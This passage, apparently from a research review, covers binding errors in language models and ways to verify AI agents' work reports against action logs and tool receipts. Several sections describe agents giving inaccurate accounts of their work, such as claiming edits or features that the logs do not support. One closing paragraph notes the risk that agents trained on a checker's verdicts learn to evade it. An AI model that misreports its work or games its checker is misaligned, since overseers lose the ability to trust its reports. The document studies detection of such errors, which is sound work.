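| Llama 2 70B | 62.1% | 69.8% | 43.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.5% | 53.7% | 7.3% | 33.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 42.7% | 46.1% | 14.0% | 21.7% |

Every model improved with further training on code, but on boxes that had changed twice, Llama 2 7B still did no better than random guessing among objects mentioned with the box (12.7%). The amount of code may explain part of the variation between models, since DeepSeek's coding model trained on 2 trillion further tokens and Llama's on 500 billion. No model was given the same amount of extra ordinary text instead, so some of the gain could come from longer training rather than from code.

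Training on mathematics did not consistently help. Prakash and colleagues had found that arithmetic training raised Llama-7B's accuracy on a simplified box task by 16 percentage points. But on the full task, one model trained this way scored 5.9% on boxes whose contents had changed at least once, compared with 4.3% for the original model.

Developers now routinely include code in training, so new models have little left to gain from this remedy. Training on code also doesn't guarantee that a model learns a sound way to track objects. CodeLlama-13B scores far above its base model, but until researchers erased its general "removed" tag, the tag made it omit objects that were still in a box.

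### Training on images

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing to Generalize* that pictures can improve binding in plain text. They trained a 12-layer transformer on a two-step lookup. The text lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, then assigns an item to each shape and ends with a question, such as which item goes with red. The model must link "red" to "circle", then "circle" to its item. After training on lists of up to eight objects, it was perfect at those lengths but averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

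The researchers then continued training the model with pictures of the shapes instead of the written list, and finally with a mixture of 20% pictures and 80% text. The model still never saw more than eight objects at once during training, but its accuracy on the longer written lists rose to 69.5%.

Patching tests like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest why. In its last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position. Position works for short lists, but shapes in a picture have no fixed order, so training on pictures made it unreliable. The model switched to matching by content, which corresponds to the lexical pointer, and kept doing so when it went back to text.

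A simpler explanation is that pictures take up many tokens, so training on them gets the model used to longer inputs. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues spread out the written lists with filler tokens that the model could not attend to. The filler alone raised the text-only model to 57.5%, while the image-trained model reached 83.6% with the same filler. Longer inputs could therefore account for much of the original gain, but training on pictures added another 26 points.

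Results from publicly released models give weaker support. On two-step questions about people, foods and cities, Qwen3 averaged 48.2% and its vision version 63.5%, but Qwen2 averaged 30.6% and its vision version 30.8%. The vision versions may also have been trained differently in other ways. Matching by content also carries a risk, since Enouen and Galhotra's least position-dependent model made more mistakes when labels resembled one another.

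### Writing down the current state

Accuracy on the box task falls with each change to the box. Llama 2 70B was right 72% of the time after one change, 44% after two and 31% after three. As with the coin trades, writing out the contents after every change leaves the model only one change to apply at a time. It also keeps the current binding close to the question, and restatements placed there usually helped small models in tests by Karim and colleagues.

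When a model writes down the state after each update, each line builds on the one before, so an early mistake carries through. If each update succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *k* updates all succeed with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. At 72% per update, three in a row would succeed only 37% of the time, hardly better than answering directly. At 99%, they would succeed 97% of the time. Writing the state down therefore helps when a single update is easy. For Llama 3 70B, which made no errors on single swaps in the tests by Rezaee and colleagues, written reasoning more than doubled accuracy after three swaps.

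The cost is a line of output for every change, which adds up over a log with thousands of entries.

### Keeping a record while writing a story

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) applies this idea to novels. Its system, NSTAgent, writes one chapter at a time and keeps a record with three parts: each character's current situation, past events that may matter later, and plot promises not yet fulfilled. After each chapter, the model adds or replaces individual entries. To write the next chapter, it receives the outline and the record but not the earlier text, though it can search or reread that text with tools.

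The main comparison was with a running summary that the same model rewrites after every chapter. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checked roughly the last 10,000 words of each story for contradictions with anything earlier. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: summary | State record | GPT-5.6 Luna: summary | State record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
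| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The record made no difference for GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, where a summary can probably hold most of what matters, but it helped at every greater length. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 100,000 words, the two methods cost about the same, $1.32 per story for the record and $1.39 for the summary.

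The record accounts for only part of the difference between the two systems, because NSTAgent can also reread and correct earlier chapters. When Wan and Chen removed only the record, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate at 20,000 words rose from 8.4 to 9.4. When they removed only the tools for rereading and correcting, it rose to 9.8, so access to the original text helped at least as much as the notes about it.

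The ConWriter system (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a scene's facts to the record only after the scene passes a check. The system lists what must be true before the scene, what the scene must change and what it must leave unchanged. If a draft breaks one of these conditions, ConWriter rewrites the offending sentences.

Averaged over three models, ConWriter cut contradictions per 10,000 words from 0.41 to 0.06 in stories of at least 3,000 words, and from 0.36 to 0.17 in stories of at least 12,000. When ConWriter ran without its record of changing facts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate in the shorter stories rose from 0.13 to 0.75, but those stories were also almost twice as long. Each setting had 20 stories, so a rate of 0.13 means about one detected contradiction across all 20.

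The two systems' rates are not comparable, because ConWriter's judge was o4-mini, which missed 45% of the planted errors in an earlier test. In a comparison on five stories, ConWriter also used between 3 and 13 times as many tokens as writing the story directly, depending on the model. GPT-5 could not reliably finish the longer stories with ConWriter. After repeated corrections, it either left the errors in place or fixed them but broke the length requirement.

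### A state table for an agent's task

An agent's software can keep a similar record of its work. Suppose a user asks two agents to change a timeout on a login page. In this invented example, the record reads:

| Actor | Action | Object | Version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review agent | Ran the tests, all passed | Whole project | 12 | Tool call 8 |
| Build agent | Changed the timeout | Settings page | 13 | Tool call 11 |
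| Build agent | Checked health, result healthy | Live service | 12 | Tool call 15 |

The build agent then drafts this report: "I changed the timeout on the login page and ran the tests, which passed on version 13. Version 13 is live and healthy." Comparing each claim with the table gives:

| Claim | Mismatch | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The build agent changed the login page | Object: it changed the settings page | Binding error |
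| The build agent ran the tests | Actor: the review agent ran them | Binding error |
| The tests passed on version 13 | Version: they ran on version 12 | Binding error |
| Version 13 is healthy | Version: the check was on version 12 | Binding error |
| Version 13 is live | No row records a deployment | Unsupported claim |

The first error is based on a real case from Yang and colleagues, in which an agent edited a list on a settings page but told the user it had changed a different card. Without the version column, the test and health results would seem to support the report. The software can fill in the actor, the version and the tool call from the action log, so those entries don't have to depend on the model's recall.

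Yang and colleagues recommend that reports follow the same structure. A claim that something works should state the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what nobody has checked yet. They have not tested whether such reports lead people to better decisions.

### Comparing each claim with the action log

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, automates much of this comparison. It takes a work report and the conversation and tool records that preceded the report. It uses their categories of false claims to pick out the claims it can check, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the supporting excerpts. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same material and prompted it only to find any unfaithful claims.

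The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that are flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
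| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |

FaithDetector missed about 60 of the roughly 480 unfaithful claims, while the plain request missed about 195. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more entries only when someone clicked a button. Only FaithDetector caught this false claim.

In one false alarm, FaithDetector rejected an agent's claim that `npm install`, a standard installation command, had generated the file `package-lock.json`, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. According to the log, the file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded in the same folder.

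Running a strong model over a whole log for every report takes time and money, but so does resolving a false claim. When users challenged one, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. FaithDetector's scores cover all false claims together, so they don't separately measure how well it catches misattributed evidence, the type most similar to binding errors.

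### Tying claims to tool results

Another approach is to require the agent to cite a specific tool result for each claim. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that issues a signed receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the number of results and selected facts, such as an email's sender. The agent labels each claim with the receipt that supports it, and ordinary code compares the two. If the agent reports five emails from Alice and the receipt lists three, the check fails.

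On test cases with planted errors, this method caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. It relies on agents to label their own claims, which models did 85% to 92% of the time. A signature also proves only that a result is genuine. If an agent cites a health check of version 12 as evidence about version 13, the receipt is still valid, so the comparison has to include the version.

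*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a tool that does compare some of these details. When an agent claims to have changed something, a small classifier finds the claim, and the software looks for a successful tool call with the same kind of action and the same named file, web address or identifier. Maxwell's live test included calls that had succeeded on the wrong target, where a binding error can look like a success. The tool caught 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest ones. It had been 93.2% accurate on an earlier fixed set of 250 replies, so results from prepared tests may not hold in live use.

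*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower, more accurate method for grading agents' work against a list of criteria. In the system, called Sauron, one model searches the action log and the final state of the files, then proposes claims, each with the exact location of its evidence. A separate step retrieves the evidence again. Code compares exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage judges claims that need interpretation. In one example, Sauron found that a saved report gave a shopping total of $1,147, while the account data gave $1,832.48.

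Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, with a fault planted in one run of each pair. It detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The best rival, which received the full log, detected 84% and raised false alarms on 13%. In a separate test, removing the log lowered Sauron's F1 score by 0.15, while skipping the second check of each claim lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. For a developer with a limited budget, log access is therefore the first priority. All the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, working as a personal assistant in a simulated environment.

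A checker also needs a way to handle claims that the records cannot settle. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines a claim that a company's agent had obtained approval for every external email with an attachment. One email contradicts the claim, and others are undecidable because their records are incomplete. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) likewise proposes explicit rules against counting missing evidence as support. Under such rules, "version 13 is live" would stay undecided until somebody found a record of the deployment.

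### When the record or the checker is wrong

A written record can preserve mistakes as well as facts. In one of Wan and Chen's stories, a superior called Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter became Bishop Haldane four chapters later. The model entered the new name in its record and used it for the rest of the story. The judge found 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the version written with a summary, which kept one name throughout. NSTAgent does not check new entries against the earlier text. GPT-5.6 Luna could have searched for the bishop's name, but it almost never searched.

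Summaries fail in a different way, because the model repeatedly rewrites them. In a story where birth dates decide who may safely watch a tape, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later gives "approximately 1963", and near the end of the story she gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. The summary is more than 4,000 words long by then, so it has room for the right year.

The bishop got a new name and Dr. Vale an invented date, so neither case is strictly a binding error. But a swapped pairing would persist in the same way, and an agent that resumes a task from its notes may have no reason to doubt them. An outdated entry is just as risky. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a reminder that still listed a cancelled promise as open made some agents more likely to carry it out.

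One safeguard is to check each new entry against its source before saving it, as ConWriter does with scenes. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes another, which is to store a claim, its evidence and the result of the check as separate items, along with the field the agent read and the value it took from that field. A later reader can then withdraw the claim without losing the evidence. Such an entry is "not a guarantee of truth", according to the paper.

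A checker built on a language model also has to bind facts. To judge the health claim, FaithDetector must match a result in the log with the right version, the same lookup the agent may have got wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share the detector's errors, which would inflate its scores. Code that compares two version numbers avoids the model's binding errors. Showing a model only one passage, as Sauron does, should also help, because the model has fewer entities to confuse.

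Training agents on a checker's verdicts adds the risk that they will learn to evade the checker. Yang and colleagues suggest a test that keeps the work the same and varies only the report, comparing an overstated version, an accurate one and one so cautious that it omits real progress. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate report should score well for honesty.
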